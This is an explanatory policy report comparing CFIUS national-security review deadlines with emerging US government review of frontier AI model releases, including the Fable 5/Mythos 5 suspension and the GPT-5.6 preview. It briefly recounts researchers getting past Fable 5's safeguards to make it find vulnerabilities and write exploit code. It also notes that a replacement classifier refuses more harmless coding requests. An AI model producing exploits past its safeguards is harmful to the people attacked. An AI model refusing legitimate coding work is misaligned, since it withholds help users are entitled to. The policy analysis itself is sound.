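# CFIUS national security review timelines as a precedent for AI release review

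## What CFIUS does and why it is compared with AI release review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS (pronounced "SIFF-ee-us"), reviews foreign investments in American businesses, and some foreign purchases of American land, for risks to national security. Its members are US government departments, and the Secretary of the Treasury chairs it. It works to statutory deadlines, handles a few hundred filings a year and allows most of the deals to proceed. *To Regulate AI, Follow the Cfius Model*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the America First Policy Institute, proposes the committee as a model for regulating artificial intelligence. US officials have begun to examine the most capable AI models before their developers release them, but nobody has settled how long these reviews should take or how they should end.

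### The committee and its powers

CFIUS has nine full members, which its annual report to Congress for 2025 lists as the Departments of the Treasury, State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the Office of the US Trade Representative, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Department of Agriculture joins for deals that involve farmland or the food industry. Five White House offices are observers. The Department of Labor and the Director of National Intelligence sit on the committee without a vote. The director must provide an analysis of the threat that a deal poses, drawing on the intelligence agencies, but has no other role in policy. For each case, Treasury picks a lead agency from among the members to work with it.

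The committee considers only national security, not whether a deal is good for shareholders or consumers. If it finds no unresolved risk, it clears the deal. If it finds a risk that the parties could contain, it can clear the deal with conditions, usually by negotiating a binding set of security terms called a mitigation agreement. If no conditions would be enough, it can refer the deal to the President. It may also suspend a pending deal during its review.

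Only the President, not CFIUS, can prohibit a deal. The President must first find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might act in a way that threatens national security, and conclude that other laws, apart from emergency economic powers, do not offer an adequate remedy. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2025) counts only nine prohibitions between 1990 and 2024, two of which the government never enforced. In 2023 CFIUS reviewed 342 filings and the President blocked nothing, but the parties abandoned 14 deals because CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or because they would not accept its terms. Companies that expect a prohibition have good reason to withdraw first, so the nine prohibitions understate how many deals CFIUS review stops.

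### From a monitoring committee to a gatekeeper

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS by executive order on 7 May 1975 with almost none of these powers. The order, *Foreign Investment in the United States* (White House, 1975), assigned representatives of six offices to monitor foreign investment and review deals that "might have major implications for United States national interests". They could send analyses and recommendations to the National Security Council, but they could not stop a deal.

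The motive for creating CFIUS was partly defensive. Oil-exporting countries were investing their earnings in American stocks and government bonds, and some people suspected them of political motives. According to a Treasury memorandum quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020), the committee was meant to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions". The Joint Economic Committee's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2006) notes that CFIUS had few responsibilities for its first thirteen years.

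In 1988, Congress gave the President the power to prohibit a foreign takeover on national security grounds. It did so through the Exon-Florio amendment to the Defense Production Act, in response to Japanese firms buying American companies with defence business. President Ronald Reagan delegated the investigations to CFIUS. The amendment also set deadlines for the process. Under the version in the U.S. Code (2006), the government had 30 days after notification to decide whether to investigate, and 45 days after that to finish the investigation.

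Two later reforms gave the committee its present form. In 2006 Dubai Ports World, a port operator from the United Arab Emirates, set out to buy commercial operations at six US ports. Members of Congress were angry about the deal and CFIUS's handling of it. They introduced more than 25 bills on foreign investment in that session, and the company sold the port operations to an American owner. In 2007 Congress passed the Foreign Investment and National Security Act, which gave the committee a basis in statute; until then it had rested on executive orders. Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) in 2018, mainly out of concern about Chinese investment in advanced technology. The act extended CFIUS's reach to certain minority stakes and to land near sensitive government sites, lengthened the first stage of review to 45 days and created a short form of filing.

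The Congressional Research Service observes that attempts to amend the CFIUS process have generally followed a particular deal that alarmed people. People propose to copy the 2018 version, which reflects 43 years of repairs made in response to actual cases. A new body for AI models would have few past cases to learn from, and its first version might be as limited as President Ford's original committee.

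### The vocabulary, in one invented deal

Suppose Norrvik, a Swedish maker of industrial instruments, agrees to buy all of Harlow Gauge, an Ohio company with sixty employees. Harlow makes ordinary pressure gauges for factory boilers. One of its regular customers is a naval shipyard.

Norrvik's purchase is a *covered transaction*, meaning a deal within CFIUS's jurisdiction, because it could put a US business under foreign control. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2018), defines both "US business" and "control" broadly. A US business is any person engaged in interstate commerce in the United States, and control is the power to decide important matters at a company, "whether exercised or not exercised". The purchase would therefore be covered even if Norrvik promised never to interfere in Ohio.

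CFIUS might also have jurisdiction over a smaller stake. If Norrvik bought a tenth of Harlow and took a board seat, CFIUS could review the deal only if Harlow's business involved critical technologies (roughly, items under export control), critical infrastructure, or exploitable personal data about Americans, the sensitive areas that FIRRMA singled out. The same would be true if, instead of a board seat, Norrvik got access to Harlow's unpublished technical information or a part in certain decisions about the sensitive business. A tenth of the shares with none of these rights would ordinarily be outside CFIUS's jurisdiction.

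Filing is voluntary for most deals, including Norrvik and Harlow's. If they choose to file, they can submit a declaration or a notice. A *declaration* is the short filing, and CFIUS must respond to it within 30 days. CFIUS may clear the deal, ask for the full filing, tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the short form, or open a review on its own initiative. A *notice* is the full filing, and it starts a 45-day review, followed by an investigation of up to 45 more days if questions remain.

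Officials then analyse three parts of the risk, as the statute requires. The threat is that Norrvik, the buyer, or someone with a hold over it, might want to harm the United States. The vulnerability is what Harlow, the target, knows about the shipyard or could do to its equipment. The consequences are what would follow if someone exploited that vulnerability. If the intelligence analysis found that a Norrvik shareholder had ties to a hostile government, CFIUS might still clear the purchase on condition that only American staff in Ohio handle the shipyard's orders.

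Once CFIUS has cleared the deal, Norrvik normally has a *safe harbor*. The government will not review the purchase again unless, for instance, it discovers that the companies made a material misstatement, or one of them materially violates the mitigation agreement. If they had never filed, the government could have reviewed the purchase at any time and, at worst, forced a sale. The Congressional Research Service identifies this protection as the incentive for companies to file when they have no duty to, even though a review delays the deal.

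### Release review, and two ways of releasing a model

Release review means government examination of an AI model before, or as a condition of, wider access to it. It concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability. The examination can be fairly mild. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a June 2026 executive order lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they share it with trusted partners. But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, already calls the system that has grown out of the order de facto licensing.

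Review can also mean that a model needs approval before release. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes a version in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would decide whether a model is safe to release. CFIUS is not the only precedent for AI release review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic has proposed a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's.

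How much a review can achieve depends heavily on how the developer plans to release the model. A model is essentially its weights, the very large set of numbers that training has adjusted. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer owns or rents, and users send questions and receive answers over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards, close an account or shut the model down. For example, in June 2026, after an order from the Commerce Department, Anthropic switched off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, cites a Harvard Law Review analysis for the point that when a foreigner uses a model on American servers, the software never leaves the country.

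The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download a copy, run it without the developer's knowledge, retrain it and pass it on. Developers lose control once they have published the weights, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. This is somewhat urgent because open-weight models are no longer far behind the leading models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, scored near the top of industry benchmarks.

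### Where the resemblance lies

CFIUS review and AI release review both interrupt companies' plans. Norrvik and Harlow have signed a contract, and perhaps arranged a loan, on the assumption that the sale will close by a certain date. An AI developer has a planned launch date and competitors with their own. In both cases, private parties may lawfully proceed unless the government objects, and every week of review is a burden on them. A fixed timetable is appealing because companies know the longest they should have to wait and officials know when they must decide. Rasser complains that AI has no trusted, standard process, only emergency export controls and pressure applied in private.

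CFIUS probably also appeals as a precedent because it favours business by default. The executive order that governs it commits the United States to "support unequivocally" foreign investment consistent with national security. The Wall Street Journal article takes a similar position on AI, praising the Trump administration for removing red tape before warning that advanced models are already carrying out cyberattacks and could next help with biological and chemical weapons.

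CFIUS review and AI release review can also both depend on secret evidence. The evidence that decides a CFIUS case may come from intelligence sources that the government will not show to the parties. The June 2026 order uses classified benchmarks to determine which AI models it covers. Testing whether a model could help build a weapon may also require comparing its answers with secret facts. CFIUS has decades of experience making decisions about private companies based on such evidence.

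Mistakes are also hard to undo in both kinds of review. In 2019 CFIUS raised concerns about the Chinese company Beijing Kunlun's ownership of Grindr, a dating app, because Kunlun would have had access to Americans' personal data. Kunlun sold the app. A sale ends the owner's future access, but it cannot retrieve data the owner has already copied. Published weights are even harder to recall, because there is no single owner whom a government could order to sell. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw access, but cannot reverse an attack that someone has already carried out with the model's help. On this point the comparison is strongest for open-weight models. Some of the most capable of those come from Chinese developers, whom an American deadline would not bind unless they wanted access to the American market.

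The comparison with CFIUS concerns procedure. CFIUS has no power over an American company's release of a model, because its jurisdiction rests on foreign investment, and the President's power to prohibit a transaction depends on a finding about a foreign person who would acquire an interest in a US business or its assets. A foreign fund that buys into an AI developer may well have to deal with CFIUS, but a foreign customer who subscribes to the developer's model or downloads its published weights has not made an investment. A compulsory release review modeled on CFIUS would therefore need legal authority from somewhere else. A May 2026 Lawfare analysis found it hard to assess whether the President could mandate such vetting under existing law while the administration had not explained its own reading of that law. Rasser wants Congress to settle the matter by passing a law that creates a review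 agency for AI security.

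## How the US government reviews frontier model releases

Without a statute of that kind, the US government reviews new models through an executive order from June 2026, its export control powers, and officials' private requests to companies. Only the executive order publicly sets out a review procedure.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of the order is about defending computer networks, but Section 3 deals with new AI models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a test and a procedure.

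A "classified benchmarking process" measures how capable a model is in cyber operations, and a model above a certain threshold becomes a *covered frontier model*. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Only cyber ability counts under the order's wording, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at designing pathogens would not qualify.

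The procedure is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. For example, a bank or a power company could use it to find and fix flaws in its software before hackers had the same tool.

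The order's 30-day period is a weak deadline. It runs up to the model's release to partners, not to the public, and the order does not say how long the partners should have the model to themselves. The government also does not have to decide anything by the end of the period, whereas CFIUS must answer a declaration within its 30 days. Under the order, a developer could hand over its model, wait 30 days, hear nothing and go ahead, with no assurance that officials would not object the following week. Section 5 adds the usual disclaimer that the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

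A developer can decline to give access but cannot opt out of assessment, because the order tells the NSA to assess the cyber abilities of AI models regardless (Breaking Defense, 2026). In *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) likewise finds nothing in the text that makes the NSA director's decision depend on a developer's request.

Section 3 ends with the clause that people have argued about most, under which nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 as a source of licensing power, but they keep whatever powers they have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

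The government was already testing models before the order. Since 2024, CAISI and its predecessor have evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic, before and after release, under publicly announced agreements. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 assessments. The order added a formal designation and gave that decision to the NSA, although CAISI had the working relationships with developers. Tillipman objects to this choice because the designation may have commercial consequences while the standard behind it stays secret.

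### How 90 days became 30

An earlier draft of the order would have given the government three times as long, asking developers to submit covered models up to 90 days before public release, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Submission would have been voluntary under that draft too. Trump was due to sign an order in May, with technology executives invited to the Oval Office, but he called off the ceremony at the last minute. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

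Tillipman writes that phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, and other technology leaders reportedly derailed the signing. The most prominent public complaint was that the draft would slow American developers in the race with China. Another concern, a legal one, was that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime. Trump signed the 30-day version twelve days after the cancelled ceremony.

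The 30-day figure is weak evidence of how long it takes to test a model properly, because neither objection was about that. It is a number the industry was prepared to accept. The draft's 90 days and the order's 30 days may also measure different periods. As EDUCAUSE describes the draft, its 90 days ended at public release, whereas the order's 30 days end at release to partners. If the government got a model 30 days before the developer's partners, and the partners got it 60 days before the public, officials would still have seen it 90 days before the public did.

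### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The first real test came within a fortnight of the order, before the framework existed. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, a British government institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

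Anthropic received a letter from the government at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. It relied on export control rules, under which giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export" even if nothing leaves the country, and it required a licence for such access. Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time.

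The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models could find the vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration. If the company's account of its own product is right, the government forced a recall over something people could already do with older models.

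The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". His letter did not mention any change for Fable 5, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). On the evening of 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that a licence was "no longer required".

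In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It had also promised to give officials expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards). DW cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick tied the end of the restrictions to commitments by the company. It is hard to tell how much the new classifier mattered. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which makes the recall harder to understand.

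The controls lasted 18 days, which is short by CFIUS standards. But on 12 June Anthropic could not have known how long they would last, because the Commerce Department had no deadline. The company had also let the government test its safeguards before the launch, but this gave it no protection three days after it. By contrast, a buyer cleared by CFIUS normally has a safe harbor. Anthropic objected mainly to the procedure. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

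### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case began before Anthropic's was over. The company had been previewing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. On 24 June Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, asked the company to start with only a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source familiar with the matter said the request was made because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

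On 26 June OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected officials to vet individual customers. Its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), describes the government's role more mildly, saying that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". OpenAI wrote that the model did not reach the critical level of cyber risk in its internal safety framework. It also wrote that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", but that going along with it was the strongest path to a wide release within weeks.

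CAISI did more testing during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had its go-ahead, which Axios reported on 8 July in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Altman said afterwards that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but gave no details. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports an interview in which he said that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

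The preview lasted 13 days. Counting the month of earlier meetings, the government had known the model in some form for about six weeks, longer than the order's 30 days. OpenAI had an easier time than Anthropic in one important respect because the government intervened before launch, so no customers lost a product they were already using. OpenAI could also tell its customers to expect a wide release in the coming weeks, though it could not name a date.

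### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said it had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to go through the text. According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, they were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so it was unclear how final the framework was.

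The White House decided not to publish the framework. Forlini (2026) reported on the day of the meeting that only a select group of companies that might take part would know the details. According to Fortune (2026), the public and much of the industry do not know which models the framework covers, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are. In mid-October, Conner found that the government had still not released it, and noted that it was also unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

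There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and an attacker might learn something from them. Tillipman accepts this but argues that it does not justify also hiding the standard and the grounds for designation. CFIUS keeps its evidence secret too, but Norrvik's lawyers could read the statute and work out whether the purchase of Harlow Gauge was a covered transaction. A small AI developer that was not in the White House meeting has no similar way to work out whether its next model is covered.

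The framework's contents are known through leaks. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports that the version companies saw on 4 August defined a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state of the art". If this is accurate, the framework excludes open-weight models altogether. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption. The text explicitly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release, according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026).

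The exemption for open-weight models seems backwards in terms of risk, because nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release is worth more for these models than for hosted ones. The argument for the exemption is partly practical. Several of the strongest open models are Chinese, and the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces". A source told Axios that China "doesn't care about that". This is a fair reason not to expect much cooperation from Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, but it does not explain why American developers of open-weight models should be exempt. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia answer that open models increase competition and help defenders, and that early restrictions would leave the market to a few closed developers.

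In August, 高 reported that the White House had not put any one department or official in charge of AI oversight. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were leading the work together. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that its heads are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The task force is to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

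The task force had formally adopted a charter by 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has told AI developers to report incidents and is working to a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the 120 days began with the charter, they will end in mid-February 2027. The deadline applies to the task force's own work and doesn't set a time limit for developers waiting to release a model. Clayton's role brings the arrangement closer to the intelligence agencies than CFIUS is, since the director of national intelligence has no vote on CFIUS.

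### Voluntary cooperation or licensing in practice

The White House says this process is voluntary. When Axios reported that OpenAI had a "green light", an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the order's disclaimer as a bar on mandatory licensing, which overstates the clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the 30-day review as voluntary. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called its limited preview voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's situation. Both companies had welcomed the order in June, and Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right".

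On the day the controls ended, however, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner takes the opposing view, arguing that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one. Under this arrangement, the government sets the standard, decides who gets early access and decides when the public can have the model. After 12 June every developer knew what could happen to it, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was not much of a free choice. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst quoted by 高, calls the result a system of "soft compliance", in which a developer has no room to refuse once the White House decides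 that its model is a security risk.

Tillipman expects the pressure to come from government contracts. The leading developers all sell to the government and want to sell more. Without a new law, an agency could favour bidders whose models have been through the review, and later accept only those bidders. FedRAMP, the government's security scheme for cloud services, is a precedent. It began as guidance to agencies and became in practice a condition of selling to them, before Congress wrote it into statute. Contractors could also impose such a condition on their suppliers, which would affect developers with no government contracts of their own. In June this was a forecast about the review, but the Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms.

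Conner's view fits the events of June and July better than the White House's does. Officials named, or at least approved, the customers who could use GPT-5.6, and the 12 June letter imposed a literal licence requirement. Conner also describes an administration that punishes companies for not complying with its requests. The Anthropic case does not quite support this, because Anthropic had cooperated with government testing before it released Fable 5. The case is better evidence that cooperation does not protect a developer than that refusal is dangerous.

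Calling the review of AI models "voluntary" may not mean that developers are free to decline it. Most CFIUS filings are also voluntary, but companies make them under the threat of a forced sale. Export controls are the equivalent threat for AI developers, who get much less in return for coming forward because the review offers no fixed date for an answer and no safe harbor. OpenAI received a go-ahead, but the White House denies having given it.

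## The legal clock from filing to presidential decision

Section 721 requires CFIUS to answer by fixed deadlines, and the regulations at 31 C.F.R. part 800 set when each period starts and how it can end. A declaration gets a single 30-day stage. A notice can go through a review, an investigation, an extension and a presidential decision, although very few go that far.

### The 30-day declaration

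Under the U.S. Code, a declaration should generally be no longer than five pages. According to the regulations in the 2020 Federal Register, the 30 days begin when the committee's staff chairperson, a Treasury official, has checked that the declaration is complete and circulates it to the members, not when Norrvik and Harlow submit it. If officials have follow-up questions, the companies must answer within two business days or ask for more time, or CFIUS can reject the declaration.

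By the thirtieth day, CFIUS must clear the deal, ask for a full notice, open a review itself, or tell the companies it cannot reach a conclusion. Lawyers call this last answer the "shrug". CFIUS can ask for a notice if it has reason to believe the deal may raise national security considerations. From 2018 to 2025, it never opened a review itself in response to a declaration.

If CFIUS responds to a declaration by neither clearing the purchase nor asking for a full notice, the companies may decide to go ahead, but they have no safe harbor if CFIUS objects later. To get one, they have to file a notice and go through a new review.

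CFIUS received 140 declarations in 2025. It cleared 92, asked for a notice in 36 cases and said in 11 that it could not reach a decision based on the declaration alone. The companies withdrew the remaining one. The clearance rate was 66%, down from 78% the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *6 Key Takeaways From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). The law firm warns that filing a declaration can lengthen the process, because companies that are not cleared have used 30 days and still face the full procedure.

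The 30-day limit on declarations is firmer than the limits on notices in one respect, because CFIUS cannot gain time by asking companies to withdraw and refile. It may ask them to do so only to correct errors or describe changes to the deal.

### The 45-day review

The 45-day review of a notice starts on the day CFIUS accepts it, which can be well after the companies first approached the committee. The staff chairperson accepts a notice on the first business day after confirming that it is complete and sending it to every member. Under a later version of the rule, *31 C.F.R. § 800.503*, Treasury must also have received the filing fee or waived it. If a member agency files a notice about a deal that the companies never reported, the review starts when the staff chairperson receives that notice.

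The Director of National Intelligence has up to 30 of the 45 days to deliver the threat analysis. If the director takes all 30, the other agencies have about two weeks to read the finished analysis and decide what to do. The director may start work before CFIUS accepts the notice. If intelligence officials have analysed the same buyer in the previous twelve months, the director can send basic threat information instead of a new analysis.

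The companies have three business days to answer questions during the review. They also have to report any material change to the deal, and CFIUS can reject the notice because of such a change. In the regulations' example, a buyer says it will leave out a division that does classified work, then discloses on day 40 that it will buy the division after all. CFIUS may reject that notice, and the companies would need to file a new one, with a new 45-day review.

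By the end of the review, CFIUS must either end its work on the deal or open an investigation. For an ordinary purchase like Norrvik's, one voting member can force an investigation by advising that the deal threatens national security and that nothing has been done to reduce the threat. The lead agency can also recommend an investigation, but the committee must agree. If neither happens, CFIUS ends its work and Treasury tells the companies in writing.

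For a buyer under a foreign government's control, however, investigation is the default. If the Swedish state controlled Norrvik, the purchase would go to investigation unless Treasury and the lead agency jointly determined that it would not impair national security. Only the heads or deputy heads of the two departments can make that determination. The same default and exception apply when a foreign buyer would control critical infrastructure in a way that could impair national security and the parties have not agreed to adequate safeguards.

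### Investigation, extension and the President

The investigation must start by the end of the review and finish within another 45 days. CFIUS can then conclude its work, with or without a mitigation agreement, or send the deal to the President. It must send the President a report if it recommends a prohibition, cannot decide whether to recommend one, or wants the President to decide. When member agencies disagree, the chair's report sets out the competing views, so disagreement is not a ground for keeping a case open indefinitely.

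CFIUS can extend an investigation once, by 15 days, in "extraordinary circumstances". The head or deputy head of the lead agency must sign a written request that describes those circumstances in detail, and the committee's chair decides. The regulations define extraordinary circumstances as a force majeure event (such as a natural disaster) or a need to protect national security. The second ground is very broad for a committee whose only purpose is to protect national security, so the need for a very senior official's signature probably limits extensions more than the definition does.

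The President has 15 days from the end of the investigation to announce a decision. CFIUS can also refer a deal to the President at any time during the review or investigation, in which case the 15 days run from the referral. Between 2016 and 2025, companies filed 2,263 notices and the President decided nine cases. After a presidential order prohibited one deal in 2025, CFIUS reviewed it again, and the new review led to a mitigation agreement.

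Together, the stages that follow an accepted notice can take 120 days:

| Stage | Longest it can last | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 45 days | 45 days |
| Investigation | 45 days | 90 days |
| Extension in extraordinary circumstances | 15 days | 105 days |
| President's decision | 15 days | 120 days |

A review or investigation deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next business day, so the process can take slightly longer than the 120-day maximum. Filing a declaration first can add another 30 days. Few deals come close to the maximum. The President decided only two of the cases that CFIUS opened in 2025, so at most two of that year's 207 notices can have used all 120 days.

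### If a deadline passes without an answer

Section 721 requires CFIUS to complete each stage on time, but it does not treat silence as approval. Under the regulations, a deal has safe harbor only if CFIUS has told the companies in writing that it has concluded its work or that the deal is outside its jurisdiction, or if the President has announced a decision not to act. If day 45 passed without a letter, Norrvik would have a reasonable complaint about the delay but no protection from a later order to sell Harlow. Under the statute, the rules on answering declarations also leave CFIUS and the President free to use almost all their other powers over a deal.

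A missed deadline would not prohibit the purchase either. CFIUS can suspend a pending deal only during its review or investigation. After the deadline, Norrvik could complete the purchase if no other law prohibited it, and accept the risk that the government would undo it. A bank financing the purchase might be less willing to accept that risk.

This gap probably has little effect on CFIUS cases, because officials who need more time usually have a lawful way to get it. They can open an investigation, ask for the extension or approve the companies' request to withdraw and refile. A new agency that copied the deadlines without these options might miss them more often, and the legal effect of a missed deadline would then become important.

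### Why cases finish at the limit

CFIUS investigated 114 of the 207 notices filed in 2025, or 55%. Cases that closed in review took 45.4 days on average, and cases that closed in investigation took 82.8 days, counted from the start of the review. The medians were 45 and 91 days, so the typical case in each group lasted about as long as the law allowed. The second median is one day over the 90-day limit because of the rule on weekends and holidays.

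CFIUS reviews averaged 45.4 days, so the committee cannot have closed more than a few early. CFIUS accepts notices on business days. If it accepted the same number on each weekday, two fifths of the 45-day deadlines would fall on a weekend and move to Monday. Reviews would then average 45.6 days if CFIUS used every available day, before counting public holidays.

CFIUS had 30 days to review a deal until August 2018, when Congress passed FIRRMA and raised the limit to 45. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Eight Highlights From CFIUS Latest*, cases that closed in review that year took an average and a median of 30 days under the old limit, and an average of 44 days and a median of 45 under the new one. The deals did not suddenly need two more weeks of analysis in August, so the limit itself, rather than the amount of work, seems to have determined how long officials took.

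With 45 days for review, officials could finish some harder cases that they would previously have sent to investigation. Mondaq's *CFIUS's 2019 Annual Report Shows Increased Reviews of Foreign Investment* reports that the share of notices going to investigation fell from 69% in 2018 to 49% in 2019, and that CFIUS attributed the drop to the longer review.

But the harder cases cannot account for the whole change. About 31% of notices avoided investigation in 2018, and 51% did in 2019. If the easy 31% had still finished by day 30 in 2019, they would have made up about three fifths of the cases that closed in review, and the median would have stayed at or below 30 days. A median of 45 days means many easy cases were taking longer too.

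The longer review therefore delayed easy deals by about two weeks, but a borderline deal could get its answer by day 45 instead of going into an investigation that might have lasted until day 75. Some of that benefit has since disappeared, because 55% to 57% of notices have gone to investigation every year since 2022.

Workload is another possible explanation. Covington's *New CFIUS Report Reinforces Understanding of Trends That Led to FIRRMA* (2019) describes a committee that was sending cases with no unresolved security issue to investigation only because its members could not finish them in time. Overloaded officials would sensibly work on whichever case was due first, so an easy case would wait until its deadline was close. However, reviews did not start finishing early when the number of notices fell from 286 in 2022 to 209 in 2024. Reed Smith's *CFIUS Annual Report for 2024 Key Takeaways*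 reports a median review of 46 days in 2024.

Incentives probably explain the rest. A clearance is very hard to take back, so an official who clears a deal on day 35 gives up ten days in which a problem might surface. The official gets little in return, since an early answer mostly benefits the companies. The intelligence analysis may not arrive until day 30 in any case.

Investigations vary more in length. They averaged 82.8 days in 2025, so if half took 91 days or more, the other half must have averaged less than 75. Some of the shorter ones may have been cases like those Covington describes, which needed a little more time and closed soon after they got it. Still, White & Case's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report key takeaways* advises anyone who files a notice to expect an investigation and plan for the full 90 days.

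The maximum length of a review tends to become its normal length. If Congress gave an agency 60 days to test AI models before release, most developers would probably wait about 60 days, including those whose models raised no concerns. CFIUS's 45 days are also poor evidence of how long it takes to examine a deal, let alone an AI model.

### Stopped clocks

All these figures exclude days when the clock was paused. Section 721 pauses every CFIUS deadline during a lapse in appropriations, which is when Congress has not approved funding for all or part of the government.

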